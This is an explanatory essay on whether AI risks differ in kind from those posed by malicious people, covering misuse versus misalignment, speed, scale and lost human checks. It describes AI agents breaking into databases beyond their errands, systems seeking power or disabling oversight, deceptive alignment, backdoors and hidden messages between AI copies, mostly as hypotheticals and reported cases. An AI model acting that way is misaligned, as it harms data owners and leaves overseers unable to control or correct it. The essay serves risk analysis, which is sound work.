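# Do AI risks differ in kind from the risks posed by malicious people with the same capabilities?

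## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write programs, search computer networks for weak points and operate websites. Criminals can use all of these skills, and some already do. The systems can also do damage that nobody asked for. People who study these dangers disagree about whether AI poses a new kind of danger or more of the danger that malicious people already pose.

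People who think AI risks differ only in degree hold that harm from an AI system is the same in kind as the same harm from a malicious person, who might just take longer to cause it. A program that empties a bank account overnight does the same harm as a thief who empties it over a month.

Richard Ngo gives a stronger version in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work.) Ngo says that people use AI as a tool today, but as systems learn to act for themselves, using one for harm will mean telling it to do something on its own. After that, events will unfold much as they would if the system had started without the instruction. The two cases look alike "except for the very first bit", and he doubts that this first bit deserves so much attention.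 He also thinks much of the protective work is the same, because a company has to monitor its systems in either case.

In its strongest form, the equivalence claim is that a malicious person could have caused any harm an AI system causes, slowly by hand or just as fast with the same system. On this view, the victim loses the same thing in both cases, and whatever would have stopped the person would also have stopped the system.

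The answer matters because defences cost money and rest on assumptions about the attacker. If AI risks are the same in kind as those from malicious people, governments and companies can speed up the protections they already have against criminals. If they differ in kind, some of those protections are designed for the wrong attacker. A prison sentence, for example, deters only a person who fears prison. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that treating AI as an ordinary technology rather than as something humanlike leads to very different conclusions about which protections make sense.

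Defences against misalignment can also make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people set them plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. They hold that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle, but anyone choosing among today's techniques needs to know which danger each one reduces.

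### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs or using websites, to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot returns text. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person gives a language model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a set of passwords. The model picks a step, observes what happens and uses the result to pick the next one. An agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The term also applies to the employer of a human agent.

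Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. At the low end, a person reviews every action before it runs, which engineers call having a human in the loop. At the high end, a person sets a task in the evening and reads the result in the morning. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that people still set the goals and supply the means, while the agent works out how to reach those goals.

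Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. The system may work perfectly throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this with a schematic formula:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

$C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the system can do, and $X$ is the outside access available to them together. The function $f_{\text{amp}}$ combines these into what the user can do with the system's help. The amount of help depends on the user's expertise, the task, the system's reliability and any restrictions on its use. The formula has no term for the user's aims. The harmful aim comes from the person, and the AI changes how far that person can get with it.

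An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not want it to have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) by Bengio, Clare and colleagues gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned the same rewards during training as collecting the coin, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

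Writers define "misalignment" and "misuse" differently. For Bengio and colleagues, misalignment covers any tendency of a system to act against human intentions, values or norms. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues use the word only where the system in some broad sense knows that it is going against its developer's intent. They classify mistakes separately, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) extends "misuse" to a patient who relies on wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even though nobody meant any harm. Writers who agree about what happened in an incident can therefore classify it differently.

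*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) uses two further terms to describe what an attacker can do. It calls a system efficient if it can finish a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times.

A human check is any point at which a person's conscience, fear, refusal, report or intervention can stop a harmful act. Examples include an accomplice who backs out and a bank clerk who reports a suspicion. The would-be attacker's own conscience or fear can also be a check. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun, and so never has to be present or look at the victim.

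### Two comparisons

"Worse than a malicious person" can mean two things, depending on what the person has to work with.

A malicious person without AI works at human speed and with human helpers. An AI system acting with no malicious person behind it differs from this attacker in almost every respect, most obviously in speed and scale.

A person with AI directs systems as capable as the AI systems in the comparison, so the two sides don't differ in speed or scale. They can differ only in where the aim comes from and which human checks remain.

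People on both sides switch between the two comparisons. The fact that AI agents could attack a thousand firms in a night shows a difference from a person working by hand. It shows nothing distinctive about agents acting without a criminal, because a criminal with the same agents could attack the same thousand firms. But replying that a criminal could do it too, given the same system, leaves open how much more dangerous the system has made the criminal.

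### One intrusion, told three ways

Suppose a company that makes pump parts keeps the names, addresses and bank details of 40,000 customers in one database. (The company and the figures are invented.)

In the version without AI, a man wants to steal those records and sell them. He spends a week reading about the company's staff, then writes a convincing email to a clerk in accounts and gets her password. For three weeks he logs in at night and looks around. He needs a friend to lend him a server and another man to find a buyer, and either might tell someone. He might also get scared, or find his aunt's name in the list, and stop. On the thirtieth day he copies the database.

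The same man could instead use AI agents. He types an instruction and sends two hundred of them to attack two hundred firms. One gets into the pump company and copies the database within forty minutes, and he later reads a summary. He doesn't need the friend with the server, because the agents rent one. The people who could still stop the theft are the man himself, the pump company's staff, and staff at the AI company who might notice what his account is doing.

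The last version has no thief, and nobody in it wishes the pump company harm. An analyst at an insurance firm asks two hundred agents to find out how quickly two hundred manufacturers deliver spare parts. The pump company's website rejects the request for figures. An agent then finds a working password in a file that an engineer left on a public site, logs in, and copies the whole database because it contains the delivery dates. This also takes forty minutes. The analyst gets a table of delivery times, and the bank details of 40,000 people are left in a folder that anyone with the link can open. Live Science reports a similar real case, in which an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website.

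Giving the man agents changes the speed of the theft, the number of victims and the need for accomplices, but not his aim. Replacing him with the analyst keeps the speed and scale the same but removes the wish to steal, along with the only person who knew a crime was under way. The analyst's agents differ from the man working by hand in all these ways, so comparing the two directly can't show which difference matters.

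### What "different in kind" could mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and a person can accept the equivalence claim in one of them while rejecting it in another.

It can refer to the harm. The pump company's customers lose control of their bank details in all three versions, so the harm is the same by that measure. Someone who also counts what happens next might disagree, since the thief has a buyer waiting and the analyst doesn't know what she has. There may also be harms that no unaided person could cause at any speed. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between expanding existing threats and introducing new ones. Their example of a new threat is an attack by a swarm of drones, where no team of people could realistically choose every flight path. That example is relevant to the comparison with a person without AI, but it doesn't cover AI acting on its own, because they considered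 only cases in which some person or organisation meant to do harm.

A second sense concerns the cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, to find where to intervene. By that standard, the thief with agents belongs with the thief without them, and the analyst belongs in a different category. The cases would be harder to separate if the analyst had written "get the figures however you can", because she would have partly permitted a theft she didn't want. Grey and Segerie say that most risks arise from a combination of causes, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a human criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

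The remaining sense concerns which defences work, and it led Google DeepMind to treat misuse and misalignment separately. Changing the leaked passwords would have protected the pump company in every version. Fear of arrest might have deterred the man, with or without agents, but it had no bearing on the analyst, who thought she was doing her job. Training AI systems to refuse criminal requests could stop the man's instruction but not the analyst's, which contained nothing criminal. As Ngo points out, monitoring what the agents then do could catch both. How much protection has to come from measures that work in only one of the two cases is an empirical question.

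According to a text by the philosopher Mortimer Adler, published by the Center for the Study of The Great Ideas (2022), two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler divides differences in kind into superficial ones, which rest on a difference of degree that has crossed a threshold, and radical ones, which have no underlying difference of degree. The difference between water and ice is superficial in this sense. Cooling water from ten degrees Celsius to five only makes it colder, but cooling it to just below zero turns it into ice.

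A difference in degree can have serious consequences when it crosses a threshold, and speed could produce a difference of this sort. If the pump company's security staff need two hours to answer an alarm, an attacker who takes twenty days instead of thirty still leaves them time to respond, but one who takes forty minutes does not. The threshold depends partly on the defender, since a company can move it by automating its response. Shah and colleagues suggest more generally that existing human abilities, automated and run at much larger scale and speed, could produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish".

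The absence of a thief is a better candidate than speed for a difference in kind. Even if the analyst's agents had taken a month, there would still be nobody who wanted the records. Whether this makes the risks different in kind depends on how sharp the distinction is between intention and carelessness, and on whether the absence of a thief changes what the defender should do.

### The grid

Four properties come up repeatedly in this dispute, and each has to be assessed for both comparisons. There may be no difference, a difference in degree, or a difference in kind. Anyone who claims a difference in kind has to specify whether the harm, the cause or the defences have changed.

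Giving a person the same AI systems does not quite guarantee that he can match the speed and scale of an AI acting on its own. If he stops to approve every step, he gives up much of what those systems offer, so treating the two as equally fast assumes that he lets the systems run without waiting for his approval.

| Property | What it measures | AI with no malicious person, against a person without AI | AI with no malicious person, against a person with AI |
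|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long the harmful act takes | | |
| Scale | How many targets it reaches at once | | |
| Autonomy | How far the system chooses its steps without a person's approval | | |
| Loss of human checks | How many people who could have stopped the act no longer have the chance | | |

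## Arguments that the difference is only one of degree

The case of the analyst whose agents copied the pump company's records is the hardest one for the equivalence claim, because nobody wanted the harm the agents did. People who think AI changes only the amount of danger can reply that a machine's aims always come from a person, so the harm in this case also traces back to a person. They can also argue that it makes little practical difference whether harm traces back to someone. Or they can deny that real cases divide neatly into those with a culprit and those without.

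### The tool argument

The idea that a machine only carries out its makers' wishes was already the subject of a quarrel in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. As Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), machines that learn may develop strategies that their programmers do not foresee. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered him in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer, which goes roughly like this:

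1. A machine has no will.
2. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
3. So whatever a machine seems to intend is either something its programmer intended, or a subsidiary intention that follows from it by rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. The equivalence claim follows from his view only with the further assumption that a machine that does harm must be carrying out some person's harmful purpose.

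Samuel had written a checkers program that was one of the first to get better at a game with practice, and he had coined the term "machine learning" the year before. He kept his view for decades, and in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel was commenting on an earlier paper, from 1952, in which Wiener himself had taken much the same position. Wiener wrote there that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel attributed this view to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited. By 1981 Samuel no longer shared that belief, and he expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had ruled out. He nevertheless called Wiener's conclusion "still valid", without offering a new reason for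 it.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's report that some of its agents had got into outside databases while doing routine research. He starts from the premise that AI cannot think for itself or act independently. To go rogue, an agent would have to decide independently to do something prohibited, and as far as he can tell, nobody had prohibited hacking. OpenAI could have told its agents to find the information without entering private servers. Higgins concludes that the agents did what software does when nobody restricts it, and that the company is at fault. Calling the agents rogue, he says, lets the company avoid responsibility.

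Part of this depends on what happened in each incident. Higgins takes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign that there were no guardrails. In the lines he quotes, Altman says only that the company is reviewing its agents' use of the internet, which fits weak or broken guardrails just as well as missing ones. Higgins also infers from the lack of a ban that OpenAI wanted to see whether the agents would hack. But companies leave out rules for other reasons, such as not having thought of them, and Higgins himself writes that the agents acted in ways OpenAI didn't predict. If an agent got round a block its developer had set up, it would be wrong to call that agent "unrestricted".

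The larger difficulty is that developers now train an agent's behaviour instead of writing it rule by rule. They write a network with a huge number of adjustable values, a way of scoring what it does, and a procedure that shifts the values towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions over others, this produces a policy, which is a set of learned links between situations and actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how the reward adjusts the policy without necessarily becoming the system's goal. The agent that ran to the coin's old spot is a small example of this gap between reward and goal.

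"Put in" can therefore mean that people supplied everything that went into the machine, or that they supplied its aims. Samuel is still right about the coin agent in the first sense, since its code, training levels and rewards all came from people, but he is wrong in the second, because nobody wanted it to visit an empty spot. The tool argument depends on people supplying the machine's aims, and for trained systems it is only reliably true that they supplied what went into it.

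Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" don't solve the problem, because a person who wants an end doesn't necessarily want every means to it. The analyst wanted delivery times, but if she had known that getting them involved breaking into the database, she would have forbidden it. The historian Sungook Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) recounts a much grimmer example from Wiener, who imagined a machine with the job of pressing the button in a nuclear war. By following the rules of the game, it might win a nominal victory that humanity didn't survive. All its subsidiary aims would follow from rules that people wrote, as Samuel required, but nobody would want the result.

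Some of these subsidiary aims may also be dangerous. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system might seek them whatever its developers had asked for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this argument credible but not yet established. They list cases in which current systems appear to have tried to disable oversight, but add that researchers can't be sure how well a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation.

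Whether a trained system has aims or only habits matters less than it seems to. Higgins could reply that it has only habits, so that talk of what it seeks is a figure of speech, and that may be right. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, training selects habits because they are useful, and grabbing resources can be a useful habit. The agents that copied the bank details of the pump company's customers did the same harm whether or not they acted from habit.

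Higgins's point about blame survives all this. A person can be responsible for harm without having intended it. A factory owner who lets a chemical tank rust until it leaks into a river is to blame, even though he didn't want it to leak. OpenAI can be responsible for its agents in the same way, even if AI can act independently, since dogs act independently and people still hold their owners responsible for bites.

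But the equivalence claim compares AI with a malicious person, and the owner of the rusty tank is merely careless. If the tool argument traces every AI harm back to somebody's negligence, it makes the analyst's case more like an industrial accident than a burglary. The old comparison with knives has the same problem. In an article that ran next to *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, a Dr. Fano said that a computer, like a knife, may be dangerous in the hands of "an irresponsible individual". Murderers also hurt people with knives, but they need to be kept away from knives, while an irresponsible person needs a safety guard.

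The tool argument concerns the comparison with a person who has AI. If it were sound, an AI system acting on its own would be a case of a person using a tool, and the two would not differ in autonomy. The argument does not address the comparison with a person working by hand. Samuel described the computer as a million times faster than the brain, and saw no conflict between that and his claim that computers have no will.

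### Does it matter who is in charge?

Ngo argues that defenders seldom need to know whether a person is behind an AI's harmful actions, without claiming that there always is one. He thinks misuse and misalignment look alike after the first instruction, so he concludes that researchers and governments should stop dividing the field into these two categories.

Most of his evidence consists of matching pairs of technical problems. The simplest pair is monitoring AI systems and monitoring their users.

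Backdoors and deceptive alignment are a less obvious pair. A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants in a model so that a particular input makes it behave quite differently. A deceptively aligned system behaves well for now and later switches to a different policy, even though nobody planted anything. In both cases, researchers search for inputs that would change the model's behaviour, without knowing what those inputs look like.

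Ngo also pairs jailbreaking with steganography. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by a person, that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent-looking, and AI systems might use it to pass instructions to one another. In both cases the defender wants to know whether some input can lead an AI to do something bad, though the input comes from a person in one case and another AI in the other.

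These pairs make a good case that the same detection work covers both kinds of risk, but the responses after detection differ. If security staff find that someone planted a backdoor, they can look for that person and check every other model and dataset the person touched. If nobody planted it, they have to examine the training process and treat every model it produced as suspect. A developer can close the account of a user who writes jailbreaks, but if two copies of its own model are passing messages, it has to separate them or cut the channel between them.

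In discussing government, Ngo proposes the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. It might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The people or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He says that "most of the time" the problem can be tackled the same way whoever is in charge.

He thinks the size and position of the coalition matter more, and gives biological weapons as an example. Someone worried about terrorists will want to keep powerful models from being posted online for anyone to download. Someone worried about governments may want them posted, because a government that builds such weapons will have AI anyway, and open models could help everyone else defend themselves. Misaligned systems vary in the same way. One on a server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that an AI company has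 deployed to a million people, or one used throughout a major military.

This is a strong argument for considering how big the attacker is. It doesn't show that defenders can ignore who leads, since who is leading would change what they should do in at least two cases.

One difference is the effect of obedience. When people lead the coalition, a system's disobedience is a protection, because a would-be dictator can't build a dictatorship with a system that ignores him. But if the AI leads, the problem began with its disobedience, and developers would have wanted a more obedient system in the first place. This is the tension between alignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, applied to Ngo's coalition.

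AI control largely avoids this tension. It means restricting and monitoring a system on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include it among their remedies for misuse. These measures can work without anyone knowing who gives the orders, as Ngo would predict.

Enforcement also depends on whether the coalition is led by people or by an AI. Police can arrest human leaders, and a government can threaten them or bargain with them. If an AI leads, it is still free to find new human helpers after the police arrest the old ones. Shutting down every copy of the AI would end a coalition it led, but human leaders could get another AI.

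The choice also affects where money should go. *Alignment is not all you need* lists responses that could be matched to each category. Societies could meet most misuse with measures they already have, such as those against bioterrorists, and with better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. People have worked on misalignment for years and still aren't sure how to solve it. On that view, a single budget for "misaligned coalitions" could easily go to misuse, the more familiar problem. The responses do overlap somewhat, since alignment might also reduce misuse if the most capable models refused harmful requests and users couldn't remove the refusals.

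Ngo's proposal best fits attempts to seize power, because people using AI would have to take many of the same steps as an AI acting for itself. It fits the analyst's case poorly, because neither she nor her agents are trying to seize power and so they don't form a misaligned coalition, although monitoring might still have caught them.

His argument is also about a person with AI. The two cases look alike after the first step only because the same system carries out the rest. A man who spends thirty days breaking into a database by hand has to take every step himself.

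### Cases that fit no category

In *Misalignment and misuse*, the researcher Katja Grace (2020) questions the distinction between misuse, misalignment and accident. She first defines them by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. She then describes a case that seems to be all three.

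Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys it without hesitating, just as firms readily use petrol vehicles even when their staff expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future. The systems' actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century businesses.

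The outcome looks like misalignment because it satisfied the systems' strange values. It also looks like misuse because people like Bob knowingly chose it. It may also be partly an accident, if legislators or the system's makers were wrong to let Bob make the decision. Grace concludes that outcomes result from many choices based on different values, and that it may make no sense to trace one to a single party. She thinks this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

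Someone defending the equivalence claim could argue from this that if ordinary cases mix human and machine aims too thoroughly to separate, there is no boundary to mark a difference in kind.

But causes can combine and still be separate. A gas explosion needs both a leak and a spark, yet preventing leaks is a different task from preventing sparks. In Bob's story, if the developers had built systems that handed their gains back to their owners, humanity would not have lost its future through his purchase. If a law had stopped Bob and everyone like him from buying, the systems could not have acted on their odd values. Either measure would have been enough, and the two are very different, which is a good reason to keep both categories while accepting that one case can belong to both.

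Bob's position also differs from a criminal's. If his competitors are going to buy the system anyway, refusing it would ruin his business and save nobody. He might happily sign a contract banning such systems if everybody else signed too, whereas a thief has no similar interest in a law against theft that binds him.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) expects most existential risk (x-risk) from AI, meaning threats such as human extinction, to come from fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He calls this risk structural and compares it to climate change, because incentives push everyone towards less caution. He objects to the term "misuse" because it suggests a villain who set out to do harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He objects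 to "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have seen the danger coming, when it was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough.

Some of the disagreement in the comments on his post is about the word "accident". One commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that people call Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, an accident, and that the president's commission on it still assigned plenty of blame. Like the rusty tank, his example separates responsibility from intention.

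In his reply, Rob Bensinger grants that the terms might be poor but defends the idea behind them, which is that when an AI system does something terrible, its developers either intended this or did not. If someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align his AI, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because it doesn't matter what the person wanted if he can't make the system do it. Bensinger thus agrees with Ngo that a malicious instruction at the start sometimes changes very little, but he draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks such a case shows where the line between the two categories is.

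Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers were aiming for the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. When Byrnes called the distinction "pretty solid", Krueger answered that intentions are perhaps best thought of as "incomplete specifications", since a person who wants something has rarely considered everything that might come with it.

Byrnes gives an example that he counts as neither misuse nor an accident. Two countries go to war, each with its own AI. The generals on both sides want to win and will accept the deaths of bystanders, and between them the two systems kill everyone. Each system did roughly what its generals asked, but no general wanted human extinction. Byrnes sees cases where intentions are unclear as exceptions, though, and thinks that if a power-seeking system killed everyone, that would plainly be unintended. Krueger thinks the unclear cases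 are much more central to the problem.

Krueger is right that there is no sharp boundary. The analyst who writes "get the figures however you can" falls between the thief and the analyst who never imagined a break-in. But cases can differ even if the change between them is gradual, and we can distinguish these by how each person would react to a safeguard that prevented the harm. The analyst who never imagined a break-in would be grateful for it. Bob would accept it if his competitors had to have it too. The thief would look for a way around it, and he could use the same AI systems the other two have to find one.

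## Arguments from speed and scale

Many people who think AI changes the nature of the danger start from the problem that human intervention may come too late. AI systems can act faster than people can respond, and one user can run a great many of them. A safeguard that depends on a person noticing something wrong and stepping in can't prevent the harm if the agents finish first, whether those involved would have resisted the safeguard or welcomed it.

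### Control that comes too late

Wiener made the argument in 1960 about machines that he thought were still worse than the human brain at the higher levels of logic. It goes roughly like this:

1. In a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People can perhaps understand anything a machine does eventually, but working it out may take longer than the task itself.
3. Criticism can therefore arrive long after it has stopped being useful.
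4. So a person may be free to stop a machine at any moment and still fail to prevent a disaster.

A machine that follows its instructions exactly can still finish before its owner realises they were wrong, so Samuel's reply that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer does not answer the argument from speed.

Wiener compared the owner's position to locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder in which the patient's muscles work but he can't stand up, because he gets no signal from them about where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch only helps an owner who learns in time that he needs to press it.

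A machine doesn't have to be fast by ordinary standards to do damage before its owner notices. In another of his examples, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible. By the time the owner learns from his accounts that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold stock has bankrupted him.

Large numbers of agents are also hard to supervise. The analyst would have stopped the agent that broke into the pump company if she had seen it log in with somebody else's password. But if each of her two hundred agents worked for forty minutes, watching them all one after another would have taken her about 133 hours.

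Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene, whoever starts it had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. On this view, speed is dangerous because it removes the chance to correct a mistake.

The trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake of this sort with ordinary software on 1 August 2012. The American stock market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that new code had set off a defective function in the program that sent the firm's orders to market. The program no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, another of the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alarms and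 didn't act on them that day.

The Knight Capital case involved neither AI nor a malicious trader, so one could object that the argument is about fast machines in general. AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* lists this objection. The same worry applies to many technologies, and it is unclear whether it picks out the dangerous ones. The objection seems right about the argument in its 1960 form. The argument is specific to AI only if one adds that AI systems work this fast at tasks that used to need human judgement, such as deciding where to look next in a stranger's network.

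### Copies and low costs

A criminal who wants five hundred helpers can pay for more computing to run AI agents instead of finding, paying and trusting five hundred people. This is what Brundage and colleagues mean by calling AI systems efficient and scalable. One of their examples is a trained face recognition system, which can monitor many camera feeds for much less than it would cost to hire people to do it.

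They also describe a trade-off that has held attackers back. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over money or information. A message tailored to one victim works better than a message that goes to everyone, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. Roughly, an attempt is worth making when

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what the attacker gains from a success, and $c$ is the cost of one attempt. Suppose a tailored message has a 2 per cent chance of getting $1,000 out of its victim, which makes it worth $20 on average. (These figures are invented.) If it takes $100 of skilled labour to write, the criminal will leave this victim alone. If an agent writes it for ten cents, he can profitably send one to everybody whose address he can find. For most people, the main protection against a skilled con artist has been that robbing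 them wasn't worth his afternoon.

Low costs also multiply accidents. An analyst who would never hire two hundred people to ask about spare parts might have agents do it. Suppose people give agents ten million errands a day because errands have become nearly free, and one errand in a million ends in a break-in. That makes ten break-ins a day that nobody intended.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, extended the argument from computers to any system of rules. He defines a hack as a clever exploitation of a system that subverts its rules at someone else's expense, so tax avoidance counts. He predicted that AI systems would find and exploit loopholes in tax codes, markets and politics with unprecedented speed, scale and scope. Scope here refers to how many parts of life computers now reach, including decisions about parole, bank loans and job applications.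 Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* adds sophistication to the list in its account of his views, which fits his expectation that some financial hacks would be beyond human comprehension.

Schneier called this "a difference in kind", though he conceded that he might be exaggerating a little. His best reason is that societies developed their ways of dealing with people who find loopholes when all the hackers were human. A government can close one tax loophole in a year or two, but if an AI system finds a thousand, no existing institution can close them fast enough.

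Schneier is comparing AI systems with people who search for loopholes by hand. He says his scenarios don't require evil intent, but he also expects that when an AI system finds a tax loophole, it will usually be because a wealthy person wanted to pay less tax. The difference in kind he describes could therefore exist even if a person were behind every hack.

Copying also makes it more likely that many systems will make the same mistake, a risk Paul Scharre (2016) discusses for the military in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all misidentify a target in the same way. Thousands of identical weapons might, because a flaw in one copy is probably in all the others.

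### How much damage before a response

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. A simple version of the idea multiplies three numbers:

$$D = r \times N \times T$$

$D$ is the number of harmful actions before a response takes effect, $r$ is the number each actor completes in an hour, $N$ is the number of actors, and $T$ is the number of hours until the response.

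Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers are emptying accounts at a bank whose staff need four hours to notice and block them. One person who empties one account an hour would empty four. Five hundred agents that each empty one account a minute would empty 120,000 (500 × 60 × 4). If the bank installs an automated response that takes one minute, the same agents would empty 500.

The agents do 30,000 times as much damage as the person, with a factor of 60 coming from speed and a factor of 500 from scale. The automated response prevents most of the damage but doesn't restore the old situation. To limit the agents to four accounts, the bank would have to block them in just under half a second.

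The formula leaves out several things, including a limit on the total damage. The agents can't take 120,000 accounts from a bank that has 50,000. Scharre illustrates this limit with weapons that hunt enemy radars. Suppose several of them use the same targeting software, and it starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person has to launch it at a particular target. The Harpy, a flying weapon that searches for targets, can stay up for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one friendly radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep hitting friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

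The response time may also depend on the number of attackers. Staff who can deal with one alarm in four hours will take much longer if five hundred alarms go off at once, unless the same fix works for all of them.

And the number of attackers may not stay fixed. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer, or Sapphire, spread across the internet. As Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reported, the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the program reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. While growth like this lasts, the number of actors after $t$ seconds is

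$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/8.5}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. One minute's delay multiplies the number of infected machines by about 130, whereas in the bank example doubling the delay only doubles the loss.

In all these cases a faster response reduces the damage at least a little. Some harms are all or nothing, and then what matters is which of two things happens sooner. If $T_h$ is the time until the harm becomes irreversible, intervention fails when

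$$T > T_h$$

Suppose the agent that broke into the pump company gets a usable copy of the database only when the download finishes, forty minutes after the break-in starts. The company would save the records by cutting its response time from one hour to thirty minutes, but not by cutting it from four hours to one. A bank usually has longer to respond to a theft because it can sometimes reverse a payment the next day, whereas nobody can take back stolen names once a buyer has seen them.

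The best argument that speed can amount to a difference in kind is that crossing this threshold changes which defences work. In Adler's terms the difference is superficial, since only the amount of speed has changed. Scharre similarly argues that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different level of risk" from ones that wait for human approval, but he bases this entirely on quantities such as range, ammunition and time in the air.

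Slammer spread faster than any defender on the internet could respond, and whoever wrote it didn't need AI, so a person without AI can also cross the threshold. But Slammer exploited a single flaw in Microsoft's database software and couldn't infect machines without that flaw. To rob a particular company, an intruder has to look around, make choices and change plans. Until recently that took a person, but an AI agent can do this sort of work without waiting for anyone.

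### Slow laboratories and slow institutions

Many physical processes can't run at a computer's speed. Cells take time to divide, and ships take weeks to cross an ocean. Machines are also hard to speed up, because moving a part a hundred times faster gives it ten thousand times the kinetic energy. An AI system that plans to do physical harm faces these delays, just as a person does.

Suppose a malicious chemist needs a hundred days to make a poison, forty to work out the method and sixty for the laboratory work. (Again, the figures are invented.) An AI system that does the thinking a thousand times faster would cut the forty days to about an hour, but the laboratory work would still take sixty days, so the whole project would be less than twice as fast. Extra copies of the system wouldn't help much either if they all shared one laboratory.

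This is a good objection when the harm is physical. The sixty days give suppliers, inspectors and police time to act, and the measures they would use against the chemist should work about as well against anyone who carries out an AI system's plan. The equivalence claim is much more plausible here than for data theft, which takes place entirely on computers.

Those sixty days help less than one might hope, because nobody will use them unless they know there is something to look for. The bottle factory shows that observers can be even slower than a slow process. A fast system can also do its damage through machinery that is already running, as Knight Capital's program did through the stock market.

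Slow institutions can help either side. Delay protects the victim when an attacker needs a permit, a court order or a loan officer's signature, but it adds to $T$ when defenders must wait for a court order or for parliament to close a loophole. Schneier's tax example is the second case, because the AI system can find the loopholes in an afternoon while the legislature still has to debate them.

### Faster defences

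AI Impacts also counters the argument from speed by noting that defenders can use computers too. If the bank responds in one minute, it loses 500 accounts instead of 120,000, even though the attackers are as fast as before.

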